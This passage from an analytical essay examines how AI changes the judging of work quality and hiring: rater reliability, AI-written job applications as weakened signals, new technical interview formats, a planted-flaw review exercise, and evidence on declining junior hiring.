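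Next the manager cuts every sentence that a rival could print unchanged. This removes most of the copy about the friendly team and leaves: "Working nights? We see hospital staff from 7.15, four minutes from your entrance. If your shift overruns, text us and keep your deposit."

The last step is to compare the result with the websites of the five nearest practices, and with what two or three models return for the original bare request. Whatever appears in both places is generic by definition. This comparison takes very little effort, but most people skip it.

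A consulting partner reviewing a report on Saturday opening for a dental chain can ask which pages would read the same for a different chain. The background on the dental market would, so the partner can cut it to a paragraph and spend the time saved on the figures for how many appointments this chain fills, which are specific to it.

Much of an office's output can be generic. A clinic's refund policy should look like everyone else's because patients already know how to read the usual format, and the same goes for a standard contract or a notice that the lift is out of order. More distinctive work is worth the effort when someone will choose between it and a rival's.

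### Whether taste can be taught or measured

Osmani believes people can train taste deliberately and suggests exercises. One is to keep a "wrong log", with a sentence for each mistake an agent makes, and review it after thirty days for patterns. Another is to write a scoring guide, apply it to fifty AI-written pull requests and study the surprising results. Osmani offers no evidence that these exercises work. The closest support is the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people caught more faults after seeing the ones they had missed. But faults have right answers and matters of taste don't, so people have to check their taste against other people's opinions and, later, results. For example, the manager who wrote down the reason for choosing the deposit version can find out in three months whether hospital staff booked.

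Measuring taste by other people's opinions works only if the opinions agree. Psychologists who study creativity have several experts rate the same pieces independently and then check how consistent the ratings are. The results need careful reading, because a panel can be consistent when its members are not. If the scores of any two judges correlate at r, the reliability of the average of k judges is

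kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

When agreement between judges is modest, at r = 0.4, the combined verdict of five judges has a reliability of 2 / 2.6, or 0.77. That is fairly dependable, but a firm that relies on one creative director has a verdict with a reliability of only 0.4.

How much people agree also depends on the material. The people who rated answers for Jiang and colleagues often split almost evenly over which of two was better, and Huston's code reviewers disagreed too. Models, at least those from 2025, are little help in settling such disagreements, because their ratings differed most from people's on these contested cases.

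A team can test in an afternoon whether its members share a standard for good work. Five experienced people rank the same ten drafts without discussion. Ten drafts make 45 pairs, and two people ranking at random would agree on the order of about half of them. If any two of the five typically agree on 36 pairs, they share a standard, and a newcomer who agrees with them on 34 has mostly learned it. If they agree on 25, there isn't much of a standard to teach, and an employer who says it hires for taste should work out whose taste it means.

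The same exercise can help test whether taste is only a polite name for seniority. The drafts should carry no names at first. If the experienced people's ranking changes when the names go back on, some of what the firm calls taste is deference. If the ranking holds, and the drafts they ranked highest later win more clients, they are recognising real differences in quality. Most of them probably learned to do this through long practice, but the firm can check that too by having the newest team members rank the same drafts and comparing whose choices win more clients.

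## Choosing people when applications and test answers can be generated

A firm that knows what its experienced people recognise as good work still has to find newcomers who can learn to recognise it. Most firms start with a written application, then use a test or an interview. A language model can now write a strong application and answer many of the test questions, so firms have to work out which parts of the process still help them judge candidates.

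### Why a good application used to be informative

The economist Michael Spence set out the standard theory in 1973. An employer cannot see ability directly, so it looks for a signal, something an applicant does that indicates ability because weaker applicants find it harder. The signal doesn't have to be useful in itself.

Suppose a careful proposal for a small programming job raises an applicant's chance of getting it by ten percentage points, and the job is worth £50 to whoever gets it. Writing the careful proposal is then worth £5. A strong programmer understands the job quickly and spends £2 worth of time on the proposal, but a weak one would need £9 worth. The strong programmer writes it, the weak one sends a standard letter, and the employer can tell them apart. The signal works as long as

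c_strong < g < c_weak,

where g is what the applicant gains by sending it and c is what it costs each kind of applicant. If a language model writes the proposal for 10p, both costs fall below g. Everyone sends a careful proposal and the employer learns nothing from it, even though the proposals are better than before.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested whether this had happened on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. They studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. To measure tailoring, they had a language model answer nine questions about each proposal, such as whether the writer had clearly read the details of the job. Five questions about tailoring counted double, and a proposal nearly identical to another by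 the same worker scored zero on those five. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two readers' scores were to each other.

Before the release of ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs where the average bid was $149. By the spring of 2024, the same improvement was worth $15. Employers had been right to pay attention to tailoring in the earlier period, because freelancers who spent longer between opening a job post and applying wrote better-tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Freelancers spent only about a minute and a half on average, so a tool didn't have to save them much work to make tailoring an unreliable signal.

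In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes proposals at the click of a button. Proposals from the tool averaged 11.9 out of 18 for tailoring, against 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and workers who spent longer on the tool's proposals got lower scores. Tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job with a five-star rating. The later sample has only 1,659 hired workers, but that is enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. The time a freelancer spent applying still predicted success, but employers cannot see it.

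Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average pay fell by 5%. Abler workers tend to charge more, so employers who cannot recognise ability choose on price and hire cheaper, less able people. Workers who were both able and expensive lost most, as employers hired them 24% less often.

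Employers in the simulation were hardly worse off, because the lower pay made up for the weaker work. A firm that gets its money's worth from cheap, mediocre work has little reason to spend money on better selection. This is probably less true of salaried jobs, where a poor hire costs far more than a $100 website. The simulation also holds everything else fixed, so employers cannot switch to a different test, and workers' ability is estimated from their bids and effort rather than measured directly.

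### Where the cover letter studies disagree

In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025, revised November 2026), Cui, Dias and Ye used data from the same site and reached a less alarming conclusion. They studied more than five million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. Only freelancers on certain paid plans could use the AI writing tool, so the economists compared how freelancers with and without access changed after its launch. They measured tailoring by the overlap in keywords between letter and job post.

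Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, and people whose earlier letters were poorly tailored gained most. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%. It also fell for letters people wrote without the tool, because employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Employers who had hired recently discounted tailoring more than inexperienced ones did. But the economists found no change in overall hiring, job completion or pay.

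The two sets of results are more compatible than they seem. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters are worthless, whereas Cui and colleagues observed the first five months after the launch, when employers still gave tailoring about half its old weight. Even in the simulation, the share of posted jobs that ended in a hire fell by only 1.5%. A market can fill the same number of jobs at nearly the same pay with different people, which totals would not show. The steady completion rate is some evidence against a large fall in quality. I therefore read the 19% and 14% as estimates of what would happen if letters lost all their value and nothing replaced them.

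*Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2026, reports two field experiments at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Language models improved application letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages, which recruiters pay little attention to. The models also removed grammatical errors but made the letters harder to read by using longer words. When recruiters learned that applicants had used a model, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

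On Freelancer.com, by contrast, access to the site's cover letter tool raised the chance of a callback by about 5%, although that estimate did not hold up under stricter checks. The tool matched the letter to the job post, which employers there had been rewarding, so it plausibly helped for a while. All these studies used early models. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, a university newsletter article, reports that Zaccaria, who worked on the Tilburg experiments, considers their estimate conservative because they used ChatGPT 3.5.

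Editing the AI draft still seemed to help freelancers get offers, though most sent it with little or no change. Comparing applications by the same worker, Cui and colleagues found that one standard deviation more editing time was associated with a 0.29-percentage-point higher chance of an offer, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. The effect of editing itself may be smaller, since people may edit more when a job suits them.

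### What employers look at instead

Employers on Freelancer.com relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past jobs and reviews. In the data Cui and colleagues used, the link between these scores and callbacks grew by 22%. In Galdin and Silbert's data, employers valued a score one standard deviation higher as much as a $28 price cut before ChatGPT and a $46 cut afterwards.

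It is less clear whether reputation is a good substitute. It did predict five-star completion, so employers had reason to use it. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything visible about a worker, including reputation, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability. Reputation also can't help employers judge applicants with no history, and by the later period 84% of applicants had never won a job on the site.

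Graduates face much the same problem in ordinary hiring. In *A proposal* (2026), the engineer Laurie Voss notes that a growing share of new software graduates with jobs come from elite universities, and objects that a degree from a famous university mostly shows that someone has rich parents. Firms also rely on software to cope with the volume of applications. *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, from Dartmouth's Tuck School, quotes Galdin on employers who get around 60 applications within a few minutes. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has encouraged candidates to fill in a separate form alongside the usual application in case the company's AI systems screen them out, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s AI Team Tells Job Seekers Its HR Filters Are Unreliable* (2026).

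The alternative is evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as the result of a supervised work trial. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who can send both this kind of evidence and polished written work. In this model, AI can make it harder to stand out, even though it makes every letter easier to write.

Suppose an applicant gains £100 if an employer believes they are strong. Each improvement to an application costs a weak applicant £10 of effort and a strong one £5. A weak applicant will make up to ten improvements to pass as strong, so a strong one has to make ten to stand out, at a cost of £50. If AI cuts the cost of each improvement to £4 for the weak applicant and £3 for the strong one, the weak applicant will make up to 25, and standing out will cost the strong applicant £75.

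If a supervised trial takes effort worth £100 to a weak applicant but only £30 to a strong one, both the strong applicant and the employer are better off with the trial. In Vaccari's model, strong applicants rely on the trial first and add polished writing only if the employer's trials are too short to put off imitators. This is theory and assumes that trials favour strong applicants more than letters do. That is plausible for a well-designed trial, but an employer has to check it.

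Some fully remote companies already run such trials, which are paid and last a week, and The Pragmatic Engineer reported in 2025 that these companies seemed unaffected by AI cheating tools. Voss describes paid internships as a larger version of the same idea. Shopify expanded its programme from about 100 interns a year to more than 1,000, and Cloudflare set a target of 1,111 for 2026. But a start-up can't supervise that many interns, and someone with a job can't easily take a week off to try another. Most firms therefore still depend on a few hours of interviews.

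### How software employers now interview

Software companies have published the most about changing their interviews. In November 2026, the trading firm Jane Street described its interview trials in *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*. Exponent collected the interview formats at Meta, Google and the design company Canva, partly from candidates. In October 2026, an Anthropic manager announced an end to coding interviews for one team in *Hunger beats tenure* (Rieseberg, 2026). Voss says people often misreport this change as company policy. In a 2026 survey by CoderPad, which sells interview software, 34% of hiring leaders said they did not allow AI in interviews and assessments. Demir (2026) cites that figure in *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration* and warns against treating a vendor's survey as a precise measure of the industry.

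| Employer | What candidates do | AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Fix bugs, build a feature and make code faster, in 60 minutes | Several models, in a chat window that cannot edit the files | Took the place of one of two on-site coding rounds from October 2025; the other has no AI |
| Google | Read, debug and improve existing code | Gemini | Pilot for junior and mid-level roles on some US teams |
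| Canva | Solve an ambiguous problem that one prompt cannot settle | Expected | Took the place of a computer science round in 2025 |
| Jane Street | Design software, check code, or produce code with a model | In some of the new rounds | Trial with campus candidates since summer 2026; most rounds are unchanged and have no AI |
| One Anthropic team | No traditional coding interview | Not applicable | Since October 2026 |

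These employers disagree about whether writing code unaided still reveals anything about a candidate. Rieseberg argues that it doesn't, because Anthropic's model Claude is now better than the candidates at small coding challenges and because the team's most effective engineers succeed regardless of how well they do on such tests. Jane Street expects that it can still recognise good instincts for building software when candidates work without an LLM.

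A task that a machine can do can still be a good test if good engineers do better on it than poor ones. Rieseberg's observation about effective engineers is directly relevant, but those engineers had presumably passed a demanding selection process to join the team. Among people who all did well on a test, small differences in score would predict little, even if the test had usefully kept weaker people out. Neither employer has published data that would resolve the question.

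Google has also tried its reading exercise without AI. One candidate for an engineering manager's job got more than 200 lines of broken code in a plain document, with no way to run it, and had 45 minutes to find the faults, write review comments and fix the code. Another candidate had a phone interview that was all conversation, first about algorithms and then about the requirements for a very simple function. The recruiter later said this round was the most informative because nobody could rehearse it.

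Voss's proposal for junior engineers comes closer than any of the other formats to testing judgement as well as verification, which seems right for a job in which agents write the code. A language model plays a customer, who may ask for the wrong thing or leave out an important constraint. The candidate uses another model to build something, and the interviewer watches whether the candidate works out what the customer needs. Voss calls it the best idea so far but doesn't claim to have tested it. The simulated customer may reveal more to one candidate than another, so the firm would have to decide in advance what the customer reveals and when.

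Opinion is also divided on take-home tasks. *Ghosts in the Interview Loop and Avoiding AI Taylorism* (Hatch, 2026) describes how ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company owned by Cisco, moved to take-home challenges that test thinking after AI cheating had broken its coding rounds. LeadDev's *Interviewing tactics for a post-LLM world* (2026) calls traditional take-home assignments nearly obsolete. Both can be right if the employer uses the submitted work as the starting point for a discussion with the candidate. IEEE Spectrum's *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews* (2026) reports that in one set of interviews where candidates could use any AI assistant, around 20% could not explain how their own correct solutions worked.

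### An exercise with planted flaws

These formats are all for software engineers, but a consultancy or a finance department can also give candidates finished-looking work and ask what is wrong with it. In the example here, a candidate for a junior consultant job reviews an AI-drafted memo. The client, a chain of ten dental practices, has asked whether to replace its reminder phone calls with texts, and the memo recommends doing so.

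The hiring manager starts with the faults, preferably ones that got past the firm's own reviewers in the past year, and picks three that people catch in different ways:

- **A source that doesn't support the claim.** The memo credits a trial at two practices with cutting missed appointments by 30%. The attached results show a 30% fall at one practice and 6% at the other.
- **Two pages that don't match.** The memo saves five hours of calls a week at each of ten practices, at £14 an hour, for £36,400 a year. An earlier page mentions that only six of the practices make calls, so the saving is £21,840.
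- **Something missing.** A good many older patients have only a landline, and the memo never mentions them.

The manager also includes one true statement that looks wrong: the text company charges nothing for the first year. The attached contract confirms this. Without such a statement, a candidate could do well by objecting to everything.

Before any candidate sees the memo, the manager gives it to the AI assistant that candidates will use and asks it to find the errors. If it finds all three from a simple request, the exercise tests only whether candidates think to ask. The manager then tries the memo on about ten colleagues, half of them known as good reviewers, and replaces any error that the good reviewers find no more often than the others.

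Every candidate gets the same brief, attachments, assistant and time, perhaps forty minutes to review the memo and fifteen to discuss it. During the discussion the assessor changes a fact, for example by adding that the receptionists also use the reminder calls to fill cancelled slots, and the candidate has to work out how that affects the saving. Two assessors fill in the sheet separately before comparing notes.

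| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial result | Accepts the 30% | Doubts it without checking | Finds the 6% at the other practice |
| Saving | Accepts £36,400 | Suspects the figure is too high | Corrects it to £21,840 |
| Patients without mobiles | Doesn't raise them | Asks vaguely who might object to texts | Raises them specifically |
| Priorities | Lists comments in page order | Separates large points from small | Puts the trial result first and explains why |
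| Decision | Approves the memo | Returns it with general comments | Returns it with requests the author can act on |
| Discussion | Cannot explain the comments | Explains them | Explains them and adjusts to the new fact |

The assessors take off a point for every correct statement that the candidate reports as an error. They count a flaw as found only if it scores two.

A software team can do the same with 150 lines of code. The program might send reminders an hour late when the clocks change, let any staff member delete a patient's record, and text only about the first appointment when a patient has two on the same day. In design and advertising, flaws are often matters of taste, so there is no answer key. Candidates for those jobs can instead rank ten drafts that the firm's staff have already ranked, provided the staff's rankings agree.

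### How much the result should count

Suppose strong reviewers find any one flaw 80% of the time and weak ones 30% of the time, and that a fifth of candidates are strong. The odds that a candidate is strong start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Each flaw the candidate finds multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, so after three independent flaws they are

0.25 × (0.8/0.3)³ = 4.74,

which is a probability of 4.74/5.74, or 83%. The table shows what happens to 100 candidates.

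| Flaws found | Strong candidates | Weak candidates | Chance that the candidate is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.2 | 2.2 | 83% |
| 2 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 34% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 35.3 | 5% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 27.4 | 1% |

A firm that required candidates to find all three flaws would turn away nearly half of the strong ones. It does better to use the exercise to decide whom to see again. If everyone who finds at least two flaws goes through, 35 people remain, about 18 of them strong. If someone who found two flaws then finds all three in a second, independent exercise, the probability that they are strong rises from 34% to 91%.

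The 80% and 30% are assumptions, and a firm should replace them with rates from its own trial run. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the rates were 57% for advanced programmers and 17% for beginners. At those rates, finding three flaws would raise the probability to 90%, but only 19% of strong candidates would find three.

### What makes the exercise less informative

Candidates share interview questions, and websites collect them. Suppose one candidate in ten has seen the exercise and finds every flaw. A candidate who finds three flaws would then have a 53% chance of being strong, down from 83%, because weak candidates far outnumber strong ones and most of the weak candidates who succeed have seen the answers. The firm can keep several versions with the flaws in different places and retire one when its average score starts to climb.

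Flaws can also depend on each other. If all three are in the attachments, anyone who opens them will probably find all three, and anyone who doesn't will find none. In the extreme case, three flaws are only as useful as one, and the probability is 40%. A manager can check in the trial run whether the weaker reviewers who find one flaw also find the others, though with ten colleagues only a strong pattern will be visible.

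Differences in **familiarity with the tools** mainly make a test less fair. A strong reviewer who normally uses a different assistant may lose ten minutes learning this one. If that lowers the chance of finding each flaw from 80% to 60%, the chance of finding all three falls from 51% to 22%. Meta reduces the problem by offering a choice of models, and Jane Street tells candidates that they don't need a highly developed way of working with agents. A firm can also name the tool in the invitation and let candidates practise with it.

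The assistant may help weak candidates more than strong ones. If it raises the chance of finding each error from 30% to 60% for weak candidates and from 80% to 90% for strong ones, and one in five candidates is strong, then a candidate who finds all three errors has only a 46% chance of being strong. The manager therefore has to repeat the check with the assistant whenever a new model comes out, which happens often in 2026.

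Some candidates get help without admitting it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Tech hiring* reports that one growing company dismissed an engineer after two weeks on discovering that they had used AI tools to cheat in a remote interview. An unenforceable ban on AI favours people who break it, which is a good reason to allow AI openly in remote rounds and hold any unaided round on site. Software for detecting AI-written text is too unreliable to decide who goes through. Asking candidates to explain a comment and apply it to a changed case gives better evidence, although nervous people explain themselves badly and should get a second attempt.

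### Whether the new interviews predict performance

None of the employers' accounts includes data on whether people who did well in the new rounds went on to do better work. This is true of both Meta's format, which is a year old, and Jane Street's trials. Voss's design hasn't been trialled. The planted-flaw exercise lacks this evidence too. The arithmetic shows how useful a result would be if the rates were right, but finding flaws in a forty-minute exercise may not be the same ability as finding them during a normal workday, alongside other tasks.

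The closest solid evidence is about interview structure in general. Voss cites a 2022 review by Sackett and colleagues, which put the correlation between interview scores and job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions, and 0.19 for unstructured ones. If a firm hires the top tenth of candidates by score, its hires would perform about 0.74 standard deviations above the average candidate with structured interviews and 0.33 with unstructured ones. This is a good reason to use a fixed exercise and a scoring sheet, but it doesn't show that an exercise with AI is better than one without, since the review came out before these formats existed.

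Firms could check whether the exercise predicts performance by keeping every candidate's scores and comparing them with the hires' performance a year later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, a firm needs scores and later ratings for about 85 hires, and more in practice because it never sees how the rejected candidates would have done. A firm that hires ten engineers a year would need more than eight years to collect that many, by which time the models and the job will have changed. Smaller firms would have to pool their records, or give the exercise to existing staff and see whether the people whose reviews they already trust find more of the flaws.

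## Deciding how much experience to hire and what to pay for it

A firm that cannot yet tell whether its interviews identify good reviewers can instead hire people with years of experience in the work. Large technology companies appear to be doing this. Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026) reports, citing the venture capital firm SignalFire, that entry-level hiring at twelve of them, including Alphabet and Meta, is about 65% below its 2019 level. Demand for experienced engineers has held up.

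Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in an interview that the company now hires more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before" (The Decoder, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*). Experienced researchers used to need a large team to run their experiments, but Claude now does much of that work.

Clark argues that employers pay for experience because it comes with judgement. But experienced people also need less supervision, and employers can check their past jobs now that a good cover letter proves little. A 23-year-old who can demonstrate judgement should be able to get hired if firms want judgement itself, but will struggle if they mainly want to avoid supervising people.

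### Anthropic's study of its own staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines the company's employment records with logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars, interviewers' scorecards and seventeen long interviews.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors among technical hires | 27% (early 2025) | 9% (2026) |
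| Juniors among technical staff | 21% (early 2025) | 14% (2026) |
| Technical staff among all staff | 61% | 56% |
| Claude sessions spent on managing agents and similar work | 10% (autumn 2025) | 22% (spring 2026) |
| Scorecards for technical jobs that mention skill with AI tools | about 5% | about 15% |
| Scorecards for other jobs that mention it | about 7% | about 28% |

Anthropic tripled in size in a year, so it may employ more juniors even though their share fell. If it had grown from 1,000 people to 3,000 while the shares in the table changed, its junior technical staff would have risen from about 128 to about 235. Junior hiring probably did fall, though. Juniors went from 27% of technical hires to 9%, so the company hires fewer of them unless its technical hiring has also tripled.

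In an April 2026 survey, about a third of managers of machine-learning engineers and a fifth of managers of software engineers said they were hiring less because of AI, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length. A majority said they now hire for different skills. Advertisements for junior jobs fell most sharply from December 2025, and core technical teams began discussing a lower need for juniors in January. Any decline earlier in 2025 may have had other causes.

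By August 2026, agents worked six hours for every hour worked by the employees directing them. This ratio is rough because the researchers counted the running time of interactive sessions, left out waits of more than thirty minutes and assumed that everyone works forty hours a week. If people work fifty, the ratio is 4.8. The many shorter waits presumably still count as agent time. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) that agents spend about 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person.

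Code commits per engineer reached five times their level of six months before. To separate the tools' effect from other changes, the researchers compared 192 engineers who took up coding agents with 74 who had not yet done so, using much the same method as He and colleagues. Commits rose quickly after adoption. The researchers also compared code that agents wrote with code that the same employee wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. The share deleted or reverted within ninety days did not differ significantly, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. That is better evidence on quality than most companies have, though teams only revert the faults they notice. Wilmers and colleagues caution that people do not adopt tools at random and that more code need not mean better code or more business.

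The study's argument that human attention limits the work is based partly on an estimate of reading time. The researchers calculated how long it would take to read all the text that a week of agent use produces, assuming people read 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026) lists the results by department in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
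|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who read one page in twenty would still need 21 hours. The comparison overstates the problem if much of the text is the agent's running commentary, which nobody has to read, and understates it if careful checking is slower than reading. Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about failures in complex systems, also notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs very little, so the 80% figure doesn't by itself show a loss.

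Employees have responded by doing what the study calls meta-work, such as writing specifications for groups of agents, building dashboards to monitor them and setting one agent to check another. One employee built an agent to sort the other agents' requests. Another complained that agents' requests for help sound equally urgent whether the problem is trivial or serious. Meetings have also grown by 20% for the median employee, perhaps because people still need to talk to each other about strategy.

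### Judgement or freedom from supervision

Researchers used software to sort interviewers' written comments in thousands of Anthropic's hiring scorecards going back to 2024. Over time, interviewers for technical jobs wrote more about autonomy and judgement and less about expertise in a particular field. For other jobs, they wrote more about understanding customers and commitment to the company's mission, and less about skill in execution. One hiring manager expected models to remain better at some fields than others and wanted people who could move between fields.

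Scorecards deserve more weight than a manager's general opinion because interviewers write them while deciding about a real candidate, but they don't show that people who scored well on judgement went on to do better work. "Judgement" also became a fashionable word in these years, and interviewers may be using it for qualities they always looked for. Hochstein suspects that Anthropic has no separate interview for judgement or autonomy and that it infers both from the usual coding and design rounds.

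The study groups autonomy with judgement, but they support different hiring decisions. Juniors and agents both need supervision from the same experienced people. If a senior engineer has ten hours a week for supervision and a junior needs five of them, the junior has to be worth more than what agents would produce with those five hours. A firm could therefore turn away juniors with excellent judgement only because its seniors have no time left to supervise them. Anthropic's data fit this explanation at least as well as they fit Clark's. Hochstein similarly reads the decline in junior hiring as a sign that managers think agents can do well-defined tasks but do not yet trust them to work as independently as a senior engineer.

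Anthropic is also an unusual employer, since it sells the agents whose effects it measured. A company that triples in a year needs people who can run new teams immediately, and Anthropic can probably attract experienced applicants whom a dental software firm could not hire. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's advertised openings in the year to March 2026. These include jobs helping customers put AI to use, which rose from 5% to 11% of all openings. People in such jobs, who might advise a bank's engineers, probably need experience however good the agents are.

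Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) looks beyond Anthropic's own staff and includes interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. As Anthropic customers, these companies may also be further ahead with AI than most. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who worked on both studies, found no significant effect of AI on the US labour market as a whole in a July 2026 analysis. According to Fortune (2026), unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks Claude often automates than among others.

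### Young workers in the payroll data

Payroll records cover far more employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data from ADP, which handles payroll for one in six US workers. An August 2026 revision extended the study to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models, then compared the most exposed two-fifths with the rest.

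Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in less exposed occupations grew about 10%. This gives the study's gap of 19% (0.89/1.10 is 0.81), up from 15% in the data to July 2025. If employment in the less exposed occupations had held steady, the gap would be 11%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the economists see no widespread job loss. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

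The economists' summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), also separates codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice, mentoring and repeated exposure to real situations. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. One would expect this if employers valued experience for knowledge that a model cannot get from text. But tacit knowledge also includes skills other than judgement, such as calming an angry customer.

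In 2025, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment in companies that adopted AI, mainly because those companies slowed their junior hiring. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews this work and reports the objection that when a firm hires fewer people of every kind, the youngest group shrinks first, even if the firm isn't singling out juniors.

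Suppose a firm employs 100 people aged 22 to 25 and 300 older ones. Each year it hires 25 people aged 22, and 25 of its staff turn 26. Thirty older staff also leave each year, and the firm replaces them with the 25 who have turned 26 and five experienced recruits. The firm then cuts all hiring by 40%. Four years later it has 60 young staff, a fall of 40%, and 292 older ones, a fall of less than 3%. Anyone looking only at headcounts would conclude that the firm had shifted its hiring away from young people. Counting new hires by age avoids this mistake, because it shows that hiring fell by 40% in both groups.

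Studies using other data also make the AI explanation less certain. Humlum and Vestergaard had earlier found no effect of chatbots on Danish earnings, and in 2026 they reported that AI adoption was not the main cause of the decline in early-career employment in Denmark. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey of households. It estimates a change close to zero in moves from not working into the most exposed jobs, but the margin of error is wide enough to hide a sizeable fall. In US administrative data, Tucker (2026) found less early-career hiring in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, but some of those trends may have begun earlier, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026).

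Beginners' jobs may not be the easiest for AI to do either. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores occupations by how well AI could learn their tasks through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Entry-level positions averaged 37.0, mid-career positions 42.9 and executive positions 34.2. The index compares occupations, not ranks within an occupation, so it cannot show whether an agent replaces a junior programmer more easily than a senior one. But if exposure to AI alone decided whom employers hired, mid-career workers should be doing worst.

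### Separating AI from interest rates, over-hiring and tax

Several things besides AI changed for young workers after 2021. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, making it more expensive to invest in new staff. Technology firms had hired heavily in the pandemic and then cut back. From 2022, US tax law also stopped companies from deducting research costs, including programmers' pay, in full in the year they paid them. A firm with $1 million of revenue and $1 million of programmers' salaries could deduct only $100,000 in the first year and owed tax on the other $900,000, despite making no profit. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025.

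Each of these explanations predicts a different pattern in the data.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the payroll data show |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | The gap stops growing some time after rates peak | It was still growing in mid-2026, and it remains after controls for exposure to rate rises |
| Pandemic over-hiring | Exposed young workers fall back to their old position and stay there | They were roughly back there by November 2022 and kept falling |
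| Tax on research costs | The gap appears mainly in software and eases after July 2025 | It remains without technology firms and computer occupations, and it grew after July 2025 |
| Education | The gap shrinks between people with similar schooling | It does shrink |
| AI | The gap grows after 2022, mostly where AI automates tasks | It does, but some of the divergence began before people used AI widely |

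Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that interest rates, education or remote work alone would not naturally produce losses concentrated among the young and in jobs that AI automates. That is a fair argument against any one of them as a complete explanation, but it is weaker against a combination. For example, higher rates could have cut hiring everywhere while AI determined which jobs employers left unfilled.

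The economists also acknowledge that the gap is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys, and that the estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data processing. They describe their results as early signs and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Most likely, AI has reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but nobody has yet established by how much. SignalFire's 65% figure is much weaker evidence about AI because its comparison with 2019 also reflects interest rate rises and the retreat from pandemic hiring.

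### Whether pay has changed

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the change in employment but little sign of it in base pay. Base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which make up a large part of what senior engineers earn at big technology firms, so their data could miss a premium paid to the people Clark describes.

Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, found the opposite pattern in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Claude to do to identify which were exposed. After 2023, real wage growth in the exposed occupations fell by 6.7%, with no detectable change in employment. The fall was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter, and top earners saw no significant effect. The estimated loss is $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

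The two studies can both be right, because averages for a whole occupation would not show a fall in employment that affected only people under 26. The result for top earners is more useful here. Their pay did not rise detectably, but it held up while pay at the bottom fell, so the gap widened. Their judgement could explain this, but so could their bargaining power or doing work that AI doesn't yet affect.

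Changes in who works at a firm can also look like a premium for experience. A team of six seniors on £70,000 and four juniors on £35,000 has an average salary of £56,000. If two juniors leave and aren't replaced, the average rises 9% to £61,250, even though nobody has had a pay rise.

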